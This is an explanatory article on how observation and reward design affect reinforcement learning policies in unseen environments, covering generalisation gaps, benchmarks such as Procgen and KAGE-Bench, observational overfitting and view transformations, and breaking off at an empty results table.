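# How observation and reward design affect the behaviour of reinforcement learning policies in unseen environments

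## Policies, observations, rewards and unseen environments

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward, a numerical score. Researchers use it to train programs that play games, drive simulated cars and control robots. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns the agent's observations into actions. In most current work, the policy is a neural network. Such policies are often brittle. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes policies that perform badly in even slightly adjusted versions of their training environment. Part of the cause is the designer's choices before training, including what the policy observes and what it earns reward for.

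### States, observations and returns

At each time step, the environment is in a state that includes everything about it that affects what happens next, such as the position of every wall and the speed of every car. The agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. When the observation reveals the whole state, the standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A partially observable MDP adds an observation function, which maps each state to the agent's observation.

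Partial observation can leave an agent unable to tell two situations apart. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. The same image of a door may fit many places, each requiring a different action. A policy that reacts only to the current image must treat them all the same way. It needs memory to do better, either a short stack of recent observations or an internal state that it updates.

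The quantity that the agent learns to maximise is the expected discounted return. For a policy π and an episode of T steps it is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward function, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The expectation averages over everything random: the starting state, the observations, the actions and the transitions. Discounting favours speed. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

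Three algorithms for finding a policy with a high return recur in the experiments on generalisation. Deep Q-Network (DQN) trains a neural network to estimate the return from each available action, and picks the action with the highest estimate. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) handles continuous actions, such as a steering angle, by training one network to output the action and another to estimate its return. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how much each update can change the policy.

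The networks also differ in architecture. In a fully connected network, every input feeds every unit of the next layer. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image or grid, which suits visual input. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, so its output can depend on earlier observations. The long short-term memory (LSTM) network is a common recurrent design.

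### Families of environments and the generalisation gap

A family of environments, including ones a policy has not seen, is usually described as a contextual MDP, a collection of MDPs with one for each value of a context c. The context may be the seed of a video game's level generator, or a list of physical settings such as pole length and gravity. In the version that Kirk and colleagues use, the context stays constant within an episode and can affect the starting states, observations, dynamics and reward, but not the set of actions.

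*Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates context-oblivious policies, which receive only the state, from context-aware policies, which also receive the context. Observing the context helps only if it is still available at test time. A simulator can provide the exact friction of a floor, but this value isn't supplied in the real world, so Kirk and colleagues doubt that conditioning on context is useful when a policy moves from simulation to reality.

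Write $J(\pi; c)$ for the expected return in the environment with context c, and average it over a distribution D of contexts:

$$J(\pi; D) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\left[J(\pi; c)\right]$$

With one distribution for training and another for testing, the generalisation gap is

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J(\pi; D_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi; D_{\text{test}})$$

The test is zero-shot, meaning that the policy gets no further training in the test environments, though a recurrent policy may still adjust its behaviour within an episode. Kirk and colleagues defend this strict setting because RL algorithms are often too unsafe or data-inefficient to learn during deployment, and because a policy that has gone through an expensive safety audit would need a new one after every update.

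In an invented example, a robot has to leave a building. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. A red mat lies at the exit in all ten training buildings. In the ten test buildings, the mat lies at the exit in two and somewhere else in the other eight.

| Policy | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the red mat | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
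| Follows the wall | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Stands still | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The mat is a spurious feature because it predicts good actions in training but not elsewhere. The policy that relies on it is perfect in training and has the largest gap. The robot that never moves has the smallest gap because it fails equally in both places. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) warns that a small gap can reflect failure in both, and reports distance travelled, progress and task success alongside the return. A test set that is easier than the training set also shrinks the gap, and can make it negative, without any generalisation.

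The gap and the test score can also rank policies differently in real experiments. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) had two kinds of policy steer a car out of a parking space. Policies in the form of small programs succeeded from 26% of the starting positions in training and 16% in the harder test, while DQN policies succeeded from 86% and 18%. The gap is 0.10 for the programs and 0.68 for DQN, yet DQN did slightly better in the test. Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. They see a case for preferring a smaller gap when the benchmark differs considerably from the eventual use, since it gives some assurance that performance will not collapse. That assurance is of little use if the policy already performed poorly in training.

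### What can change between training and test

An unseen environment may just be a new sample from the training distribution. If a policy trains on 200 levels from a random generator and is then tested on new levels from the same generator, failure means it has memorised the training levels. Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests use contexts that the training distribution did not cover. In the parking task, for example, the space between the neighbouring cars measured 12.0 to 13.5 units in training but only 11.0 to 12.0 in the test.

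Some experiments include both kinds of test. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, draw three non-overlapping sets of 20 contexts, one for training, one for tests inside the training range and one for tests beyond it. In an intermediate case, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation, each value is familiar but the combination is new. For example, an agent that has balanced short, light poles and long, heavy ones might be tested on a long, light pole.

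The label "OOD" does not tell the reader what has changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose to name the part of the interaction that differs. They split the probability of one step into factors:

$$p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s)\, p(o \mid s)\, p(a \mid s, o)\, p(s' \mid s, a)\, p(r \mid s, a, s')$$

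Here o is the observation and s′ is the next state. At the start of an episode, p(s) is the distribution of starting states, where a state includes the arrangement of the scene. The familiar kinds of shift correspond to different factors.

| Shift | Factor that changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | p(o \| s) | The same road in different light |
| Layout | p(s) at the start | Walls or bends in new places |
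| Size | p(s) at the start | A 100×100 grid after training on 8×8 |
| Dynamics | p(s′ \| s, a) | Less friction, or a reversed control |
| Goal | p(r \| s, a, s′) | A different object to fetch |

The remaining factor, p(a | s, o), changes when the same trained policy runs differently, for instance at lower numerical precision.

These shifts make different demands. Under a change of appearance the right action in each state stays the same, and only the policy's input differs. Cherepanov and colleagues express this through an induced state policy, which for a countable set of observations is

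$$\pi_c(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, p_c(o \mid s)$$

Suppose a policy turns with probability 0.9 when the image ahead is grey and 0.1 when it is brown. If walls are grey in the training environments and brown in the test environments, the agent turns in front of a wall nine times in ten in training and once in ten in testing. The same policy over images thus induces two different policies over the states of the underlying task. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that, for a policy without memory, the whole effect of a purely visual shift is the difference in return between these two induced policies.

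A change of dynamics can be harder for a policy to handle, because the right action may change too. Benad and colleagues distinguish environments in which one policy can do well across all contexts, as often happens with moderate changes in mass or gravity, from those in which no single policy can. Their main example of the second kind is a control that works in reverse in half of the contexts. A policy with neither memory nor information about the context must then do badly in at least one of them, however well the designer has chosen its other inputs. A change of goal raises a similar problem, and the policy often needs some indication of the new goal.

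Success under one kind of shift is weak evidence of success under another. In the benchmark results and grid-world experiments that Wibowo and colleagues examined, the ranking of methods varied with which component had shifted.

### Task reward and training reward

The reward in the formula for the return has two jobs that need not go together. It defines success, and it drives learning. The task reward is the measure by which the designer judges the policy at test time, and the training reward is what the learning algorithm actually maximises. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, make the separation explicit with a weighted sum:

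$$r_{\text{train}} = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, r_{\text{int}}$$

The term $r_{\text{int}}$ is the intrinsic reward, and λ sets its weight. The policy learns from the sum, but Zheng and colleagues evaluate it only on the task reward, which they call "extrinsic". They argue that training on a different reward can help because every real learner has limited memory, data and computation, and may never find the policy that is best for the task reward.

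Adding a term to the reward can lead the agent to learn the wrong behaviour. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. A bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to each state, avoids this problem because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged and alters only how easily the agent finds it. This also limits its use for improving behaviour in unseen environments. If the best policy for the training tracks is reckless, the bonus cannot make a careful policy optimal there, so the designer has to change the reward in a way that changes which policy is optimal.

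"Intrinsic reward" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. One is a reward that expresses a preference the designer wants the finished policy to have. *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, the version of Rajabpour and colleagues' work that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, uses the phrase "cautious intrinsic reward functions" in this sense. These functions put less weight on forward speed when training a simulated racing car.

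The older and more common use is for an exploration bonus, a reward for reaching new, surprising or varied states. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) includes a simple count-based example, in which an observation that has already occurred N times gives a reward of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$. The reward is 1 on the observation's first appearance, 0.5 on its fourth and 0.1 on its hundredth.

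An exploration bonus and a preference for caution differ in how long the term should last. The bonus is meant to improve the experience the agent gathers, and designers often let its weight decay during training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the optimal one. A preference for caution is meant to create that bias, so its term should remain.

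### Where the two choices enter the training loop

A typical training run repeats the following steps.

1. The simulator draws a context from the training distribution and sets up a starting state.
2. The observation function turns the state into the policy's input.
3. The policy chooses an action, and the environment moves to its next state.
4. The training reward assigns a number to that step.
5. The learning algorithm uses the accumulated observations, actions and rewards to update the policy.

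The designer's choice of observation takes effect at step 2. In the example of the grey and brown walls, suppose the image is replaced with a single feature that records whether a wall is directly ahead. Both colours now produce the same input, so the induced policy is identical in the two environments and the gap due to colour is zero. An input reduced to a few features in this way is a sparse observation. This is unrelated to sparse reward, which means that almost every step gives no reward. A sparse observation may also merge states that require different actions, as with the doors in the maze.

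The choice of training reward takes effect at step 4, where it changes which policy the algorithm learns but not the policy's input. At test time, steps 4 and 5 no longer happen and only the task reward counts. A sparse observation therefore still filters the policy's input in an unseen environment, whereas a cautious reward can help only through the behaviour the policy learned in training.

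## What benchmarks change between training and test

A better test score is evidence for a new observation or reward design only if the experimenter knows what else changed. Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments suited to testing generalisation, and most of them (34) combine different kinds of variation. Ten change only what the agent sees, one changes only the dynamics, and none changes only the reward.

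### Generated levels

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade-style games in which an algorithm generates each level from a single random number. The number determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when characters appear. The image size, the set of 15 actions and the basic rules of each game stay the same. A policy trains on 500 levels at the hard setting, or 200 at the easy one, and is then tested on levels from the full distribution.

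Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO policies on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. The policies overfitted to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. Once the set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised the training score in many games, whereas in supervised learning the training score usually falls as the data grow. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which a wide mix of levels helps the policy learn skills that carry over from one level to the next.

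In another experiment, the levels came in a fixed order during training, and the agent had to complete each level to reach the next. Most policies became competent on the first several levels. Testing them with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Procgen can show that a policy fails on new levels but gives little help in finding out why. A new level may have unfamiliar artwork, an unfamiliar arrangement of platforms, or both. Kirk and colleagues point out that the researcher controls only how many levels the policy trains on. They recommend environments that generate some of the detail at random but let the researcher control the main factors.

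MiniGrid is a family of small grid worlds. According to *BabyAI* (2018), each tile holds at most one object, such as a wall, a door, a key or a ball. The agent sees only part of the grid, along with a text description of its goal. Most of the environments generate a new room for every episode (*Rank the Episodes*, 2021), and researchers can make the task harder by changing the room size. They usually train the agent on nearly all possible rooms and test it on the rest. Kirk and colleagues consider this a weak test because it checks for little beyond memorisation. Training on small rooms and testing on large ones is more demanding.

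The MiniGrid reward needs care in such a test. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the formula for an episode in which the agent reaches its goal:

$$R = 1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{step limit}}$$

An agent that fails to reach the goal earns 0. Larger environments have higher step limits, so returns from different sizes are not directly comparable. An agent that reaches the goal in 50 steps earns 0.55 under a limit of 100 and 0.89 under a limit of 400. The share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal is a safer measure for comparing sizes.

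### New images for the same task

Other benchmarks keep the task the same and change only its appearance. Several build on the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), a collection of simulated bodies that a policy learns to move. The agent normally sees the body from a fixed camera against a plain, static background. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, in which a policy trains in one unchanging environment and then faces four test sets. Two randomise the colours of the background, the floor and the body, and the other two replace the background with natural video.

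*The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) varies camera position as well as colour and background, either separately or together. The methods tested coped fairly well with colours they had not seen in training, but combinations of distractions were especially hard. The methods' relative performance also differed considerably from that in the suite without distractions, so a ranking from clean images is a poor guide to performance on altered ones.

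KAGE-Bench separates the visual factors more finely. Its environment is a two-dimensional platform game in which a character runs to the right for 500 steps. The policy receives one colour image at a time and can move left, move right or jump. Cherepanov and colleagues created 34 pairs of training and test configurations, grouped into six suites. The two configurations in each pair differ in a single visual parameter, such as the background colour, and have the same dynamics and reward.

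This design lets them attribute the whole gap to the policy's response to the images. The argument rests on the induced state policy $\pi_c(a \mid s)$, the average of a memoryless policy's choices over the images it might see in state s under visual configuration c. Let M be the hidden environment, which has the same states, dynamics and rewards but reveals the state directly. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that running π on the images produces the same distribution over sequences of states and actions as running $\pi_c$ in M. The returns are therefore equal, and the gap between a training configuration c and a test configuration c′ is

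$$J(\pi; c) - J(\pi; c') = J(\pi_c; M) - J(\pi_{c'}; M)$$

The proof starts with one step of the game, in which the current state determines the probabilities of the images, and the image determines the probabilities of the actions. Because the policy has no memory, averaging over the images gives exactly $\pi_c(a \mid s)$. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so it has the same probabilities in both environments. Both runs start from the same distribution of states and follow the same rules at every step, so their sequences of states and actions have the same distribution. So does anything computed from those sequences, including distance and success.

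The theorem does not cover recurrent policies, whose actions can also depend on earlier images. Some configurations pick one of several backgrounds at the start of an episode and keep it. The theorem then applies to each background separately, and the overall gap is a difference between averages. The theorem does not estimate the size of the gap or identify the feature that misled the policy, so both need experiments.

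### What KAGE-Bench found

Cherepanov and colleagues trained a convolutional PPO policy with ten seeds for each pair. An episode counts as a success if the character travels at least 490 units, and an ideal run covers about 500.

| Suite | Pairs | Success in training | Success in test | Distance in training | Distance in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters (brightness, hue, noise) | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 431.2 | 380.6 |
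| Effects (added point lights) | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 426.3 | 337.7 |
| Layout | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 452.3 | 434.1 |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 463.4 | 322.7 |
| Distractors | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 413.5 | 397.0 |
| Agent appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 396.5 | 386.9 |

The "layout" suite has a misleading name. Its single pair changes the colour of the platforms from cyan to red but keeps their arrangement the same, so it does not test policies on new level layouts.

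The averages also hide large differences within a suite. In five of the ten background pairs, policies trained only on a black background, and test success was 0.07 or lower in every case. In the other five pairs, it was at least 0.65. Policies that trained on three background images did as well on a new image as on the old ones. Among the distractors, extra characters in the scenery made almost no difference to an agent drawn as a skeleton, but seven moving shapes that looked the same as the agent cut success from 0.75 to 0.06.

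A suite's average therefore depends heavily on which pairs it contains. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a pilot run with the same kind of PPO policy, and they caution against treating the order of the suites as a universal ranking of difficulty. The results for individual pairs are stronger evidence. In these, a single visual change often made a competent policy fail.

### When the return is misleading

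In the table, distance often fell much less than success. Under the filters, the character still covered 88% of its training distance on average, but success dropped by 87%. The policies kept running to the right but no longer finished in time.

The return does not capture this well. With the game's default weights, the reward for one step is

$$r = 0.2\,d - 10\,j - 0.1 - 5\,i$$

where d is new forward distance, j is 1 if the agent jumps, and i is 1 if it makes no horizontal progress. One unnecessary jump cancels the reward for 50 units of progress. The return therefore depends a great deal on how often the agent jumps or gets stuck, and only indirectly on whether it finishes.

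Four of the pairs show how far the measures can diverge. Each cell gives the training value followed by the test value.

| Change at test time | Distance | Return | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random colour jitter | 407 → 421 | −217 → −500 | 0.80 → 0.07 |
| Random pixel noise | 456 → 427 | −159 → −369 | 0.90 → 0.13 |
| Agent drawn as a line instead of a circle | 373 → 362 | −306 → −496 | 0.70 → 0.49 |
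| Hue shifted by 180 degrees | 453 → 347 | −128 → −856 | 0.86 → 0.01 |

Pixel noise and the line-shaped agent reduced return by similar amounts, 210 and 190, but the noise eliminated 86% of the successes and the new shape only 30%. Under colour jitter, the average distance rose slightly. The increase is well within the variation between seeds, but a researcher who measured only distance would have seen no problem.

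A policy can have a higher return than another and still succeed less often. A fixed policy that moves right and jumps at every step succeeds in 59% of episodes, with a return of about −5,000. The PPO policy under the hue shift has a much higher return, −856, but succeeds in 1% of episodes.

The threshold for success is close to the best possible distance, so an agent that loses a little over ten steps can fail after an otherwise good run. A drop in success from 0.80 to 0.07 therefore does not mean that the policy has lost the ability to play. Cherepanov and colleagues recommend reading success together with the return.

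### A hidden rule that changes

In these visual tests, the right action in each state stays the same. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) instead keeps the observation format the same and changes the dynamics. The state is a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step the agent flips one cell, and then a hidden rule updates the whole row, setting each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. The agent sees the row and the time, and has 32 steps to turn every cell to 0.

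A new rule applies in each training episode, and the test uses 30 rules that never occurred in training. Pan ran 20 seeds for each of seven learning methods. Success rates were low even on the training rules and fell further on the new ones. PPO fell from 7.0% to 4.2%, and the best DQN variant from 8.2% to 5.6%. The confidence intervals for the training and test scores do not overlap, so chance variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the drops.

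The low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the task. A planner that knew the true rule but considered only 512 eight-action sequences at each step succeeded in 18.7% of episodes. From some starting rows, the goal may be impossible to reach. Pan also tested a controller that updates a probability for each candidate rule after every transition. It succeeded in 27.3% of episodes with the training rules and 20.2% with the new ones. Inferring the hidden rule therefore raised success rates considerably but did not remove the gap between training and new rules.

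Some of that gap may come from a harder test set. Of the 30 test rules, 22 are chaotic, meaning that they produce irregular patterns. In a separate experiment, Pan trained and tested each policy on a single rule. The policies almost always succeeded on two of the simpler rules and never succeeded on the two chaotic ones. A test set of mostly chaotic rules would lower any learner's score, whether or not the learner generalises, so the results for each type of rule are more informative than the overall average.

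Pan's distance measure does not help settle the matter, and the success rates are more reliable evidence. The measure is supposed to be the share of cells that are wrong at the end of an episode, but in the main results it always equals one minus the success rate, even though complete failure on the chaotic rules left only about half of the cells wrong in the single-rule experiments.

### Errors in comparing methods

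Training runs of the same method can end very differently, so results from a small number of seeds may be misleading. In KAGE-Bench, all nine filter pairs train without any filter, so the training setup is the same for each, yet mean training success over ten seeds ranged from 0.60 to 1.00. If one run in five fails to learn, an experiment with three seeds has a 51% chance of including no failures, which would make it look as if the method always works. The main Procgen results use three or four seeds per game.

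Scores from different games also need a common scale before anyone averages them. Cobbe and colleagues use the normalised return

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are approximate bounds for each game. Without this step, the games with the largest scores would dominate the average. The result still depends on the chosen bounds, and an average over 16 games can hide a failure in one of them.

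Comparisons are also less reliable when researchers copy baseline scores from an earlier publication. In their work on programmatic policies, Rajabpour and colleagues did this for Karel, a grid world in which a simulated robot moves around and handles markers. They compared 30 new seeds of their neural policy with five seeds per method from an earlier paper. Differences in software, tuning or training time may account for some of the difference in scores. Rerunning the old baselines alongside the new method would remove most of this doubt.

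The same comparison changed both the observation and the network. The older convolutional policy saw the whole grid, while the new one saw only the nearby cells and its own last action, and used a simpler, fully connected network. Either change could have helped. In Procgen, changing the network alone made a large difference. Bigger convolutional networks generalised better, and a small one from earlier work almost completely failed to train. An experimenter could separate the two effects by training both networks on both observations, as far as the input formats allow, and comparing all four combinations.

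Researchers can also tune a method to the test without training on it. KAGE-Bench reports the best score each run achieved at any of its periodic evaluations, about five per run, and the best test score can come from a different point in training than the best training score. Cherepanov and colleagues chose this measure to estimate how well a method could transfer in principle, but someone deploying a policy in an unseen environment would not know which version to pick. The reported test scores are therefore optimistic, which makes the near-total failures more convincing.

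Training images can also build in prior knowledge of the test. The method in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) blends its training images with random photographs or distorts their textures. It is then tested on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, where colours change and videos replace the background. Because the policy has trained on similar kinds of change, though not on the exact test images, its success is weaker evidence that it would handle a change nobody anticipated.

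Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues warn in *Building2Building* (2026) that repeated use of the same tests can produce methods that suit those tests and little else. One safeguard is to keep part of the test secret. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that the organisers of a 2020 competition based on Procgen created four extra games for evaluation. Another safeguard is to introduce new benchmarks, and *Building2Building* provides one with 6,000 simulated buildings in which a policy controls the heating and ventilation.

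### Testing an observation or a reward

Any of these benchmarks can show whether one observation beats another if the rest of the training stays the same, but they differ in how precisely they show why. A gain on KAGE-Bench comes from better handling of one known visual change, while a gain on Procgen could come from better handling of new artwork, new layouts or both.

To test reward design, the experimenter must be able to change the training reward while judging every policy by the same task reward. The test should also include situations in which the best behaviour differs from that in training. KAGE-Bench meets the first requirement because it measures success separately from the reward. It is less suitable for the second because its visual changes do not alter the best behaviour in each state.

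Building2Building comes closer to testing reward design. Its reward penalises uncomfortable temperatures and, with an adjustable weight, energy use. In one group of tests, the climate and the building's construction change while the reward stays fixed. A researcher could train policies with different energy weights, then evaluate them all in new buildings using the same weight. Another group of tests changes the reward between training and testing, which measures adaptation to a new goal rather than the effect of the training reward's design.

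| Benchmark | What it can isolate |
|---|---|
| KAGE-Bench | Observation design, for one visual change at a time |
| Distracting Control Suite | Observation design, for colour, camera or background |
| DMControl Generalization Benchmark | Observation design, though its colour tests change several objects together |
| MiniGrid | Observation design under new layouts or sizes, if the network stays comparable |
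| Tape | The value of adding memory or information about the rule; also reward design, since exact success is separate from the training reward |
| Building2Building | Reward design under new dynamics |
| Procgen | Neither, because appearance and layout change together |

The reward design entries describe what these benchmarks make possible. Pan did not compare different training rewards and listed sensitivity to the reward's form as a remaining uncertainty. The direct evidence on cautious rewards comes from TORCS, a car-racing simulator in which the test tracks can have sharper bends than the training track.

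## Showing the policy less of its surroundings

The simplest way to change a policy's observation is to leave part of it out, so that the network cannot learn to rely on that part. Choosing what to remove is difficult because a detail that hurts the policy's performance in one game may determine the outcome of another.

### Observational overfitting

During training, a network can learn to base its actions on anything in the observation that correlates with reward. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term observational overfitting for policies that depend on features with no bearing on how the task works. Their example is the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where a character earns reward for moving right. They trained policies on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence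 a network's output, showed that the policies relied heavily on the scoreboard and timer in the corner of the screen. The levels play out so predictably that the timer is a good guide to the character's progress.

Song and colleagues then trained a policy that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target, a reward of 5,000. In another test, they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle and trained on the rest of the image. Mean test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one convolutional network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The gain of about 10% is modest, but other misleading features were still visible. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which slide backwards as the character runs forward.

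Song and colleagues describe such cases with a simple model. The observation in level θ is

$$o = h(f(s),\, g_\theta(s))$$

where s is the state, f gives the features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the character and its enemies, $g_\theta$ gives features whose relation to the state changes from level to level, and h joins them into one observation. A policy can often solve the training levels with either kind of feature.

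Training alone may not produce the policy that generalises, as an invented example shows. Suppose the state is a single number s, the correct action is also s, and the policy computes $a = w_1 o_1 + w_2 o_2$. In the only training level, both inputs equal s, so any weights that add up to 1 give the correct action. In the test level, the second input has the opposite sign, so the action becomes $(w_1 - w_2)s$. The weights (1, 0) still give the correct action, but (0.5, 0.5) give 0 and (0, 1) give $-s$. Gradient descent from zero weights ends at (0.5, 0.5), because the two inputs are identical throughout training and their weights receive identical updates. Removing the second input leaves $w_1 = 1$ as the only solution, and it generalises to the test level.

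Song and colleagues prove a more general version for a one-step linear control problem, where gradient descent from random starting weights always leaves a generalisation gap. In their experiments on linear problems with more steps, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

### Centring, turning and cropping the view

Many games show a fixed map from above, with a small character moving around on it. A network playing from this image has to find the character and work out where everything else is relative to it. *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Ye, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) tests three transformations that do part of this work in advance.

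Translation shifts the image so that the character, or avatar, is always in the centre, and fills the empty space with black. A key two cells to the left of the avatar then appears in the same place in the image wherever the avatar stands.

Rotation turns the image so that the avatar always faces up. This changes the meaning of the actions, so the designer has to rotate them back before passing them to the game. Number the directions clockwise, with up as 0, right as 1, down as 2 and left as 3. If the avatar faces direction d on the original map and the network picks direction u in the rotated image, the game should receive

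$$a = (u + d) \bmod 4$$

Suppose the avatar faces right, so d is 1. If the network outputs 0 (straight ahead), the game receives 1 and the avatar moves right. If the network outputs 3 (left), the game receives 0 and the avatar moves up the map, which is to its left.

Cropping keeps only a small window around the avatar, for example 5×5 cells. It always includes translation, which leaves six possible combinations of the three transformations. Ye and colleagues trained three convolutional policies for each combination on four games:

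- In Zelda, the avatar has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies. The policy trains on 5 levels and is tested on 45 others.
- Simple Zelda has only the key and the door, with no walls to navigate. Both objects are to the left of the avatar's starting point in every training level and to the right in every test level.
- In Boulderdash, the avatar has to collect ten diamonds and reach an exit without meeting an enemy or a falling boulder. There are 5 training levels and 50 generated test levels.
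- Solarfox has the same split. The player steers a spaceship that never stops moving, and has to collect every diamond without hitting a bullet or the edge of the map.

Each cell below gives the percentage of wins in training followed by the percentage in the test.

| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Boulderdash | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed map | 100.0 → 0.0 | 76.7 → 0.4 | 19.0 → 0.0 | 87.7 → 49.0 |
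| Rotated | 100.0 → 70.5 | 81.0 → 1.1 | 12.3 → 0.1 | 29.5 → 1.5 |
| Translated | 100.0 → 3.8 | 78.7 → 1.0 | 30.0 → 0.2 | 87.0 → 86.1 |
| Translated and rotated | 100.0 → 49.0 | 75.0 → 0.9 | 28.3 → 0.0 | 74.0 → 55.1 |
| Cropped | 100.0 → 14.9 | 66.7 → 5.2 | 8.3 → 0.8 | 95.7 → 90.7 |
| Cropped and rotated | 99.9 → 62.9 | 65.7 → 22.0 | 10.7 → 1.0 | 85.5 → 86.4 |

In Simple Zelda, when the map is shown in a fixed orientation, the policy can win every training level by going left, which fails in every test level. Rotating the image to match the avatar's direction is enough on its own to raise test wins to 70.5%. The avatar starts each episode facing a random direction, and when it faces down, the rotated image shows a key from the left side of the map on the right. The training images therefore already include arrangements like those in the test levels, even though the test maps are new.

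In Zelda, no policy that sees the whole map wins more than 1.1% of test episodes, but a policy whose view is both cropped and rotated wins 22.0%. Any new map, taken as a whole, will differ from the only five levels used in training, though small patches of wall and floor recur from one level to the next.

In Solarfox, rotation alone cuts test wins from 49.0% to 1.5%. Training wins also fall, from 87.7% to 29.5%, so the policy mostly fails to learn the game even in training. Ye and colleagues suggest that rotation makes it harder to extract the relative positions of the ship, the bullets and the edges. Without centring, every turn of the ship moves the whole scene, including the ship, within the image.

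Test results on Boulderdash stay at or below 1% under every view. The observation doesn't show how many diamonds the policy has collected, and in some levels it can't collect them all. Ye and colleagues think a visible counter or some form of memory might help.

These results also separate the effect of the coordinate system from the effect of what is visible, which other comparisons mix together. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) points out that, in MiniGrid, replacing the usual local view with the full grid changes both. Translation changes only the coordinates. In Solarfox, translation accounts for most of the improvement, from 49.0% to 86.1%, and hiding the distant parts of the map adds less than five points. In Zelda, translation has almost no effect unless cropping also removes most of the map.

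Cropping and rotating the view did not work well until Ye and colleagues also replaced the avatar with a plain coloured square. In early trials on Simple Zelda without this change, the policies still went towards the left of the original map. The avatar's picture turned with the rest of the image, so the policies could detect the original orientation from its few pixels, even though rotation was supposed to remove that information. Replacing every other object with a square too made little further difference.

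*SID* (2026) made a similar comparison in robot manipulation, with policies that learn from human demonstrations instead of rewards. One camera was mounted on the robot's arm and another stood apart from it, and both recorded the same 50 demonstrations. Policies with identical networks did significantly better with the camera on the arm. Part of the reason is specific to *SID*'s method, which moves the arm until the camera's view resembles the training images and cannot do this with a stationary camera.

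### From small grids to large ones in Karel

The strongest results for reducing the observation come from the Karel grid world. Rajabpour and colleagues trained policies on grids of 8×8 or 12×12 cells and tested them on grids of 100×100. In the StairClimber task, the robot climbs a staircase to a marker, and in Maze it has to find a marker in a maze. TopOff rewards it for adding markers to cells that already have one, FourCorner involves a marker in each corner of the grid, and Harvester requires it to collect a marker from every cell.

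Their policy, a small fully connected network trained with PPO, receives the same local perceptions as the programs in earlier work: whether the cells ahead, to the left and to the right are clear, and whether there is a marker on the robot's own cell. It also receives the robot's last action. The other three rows of the table come from *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which introduced LEAPS, a method that searches for programs. Each table entry gives the mean return on the small grid followed by the return on the 100×100 grid.

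| Method | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
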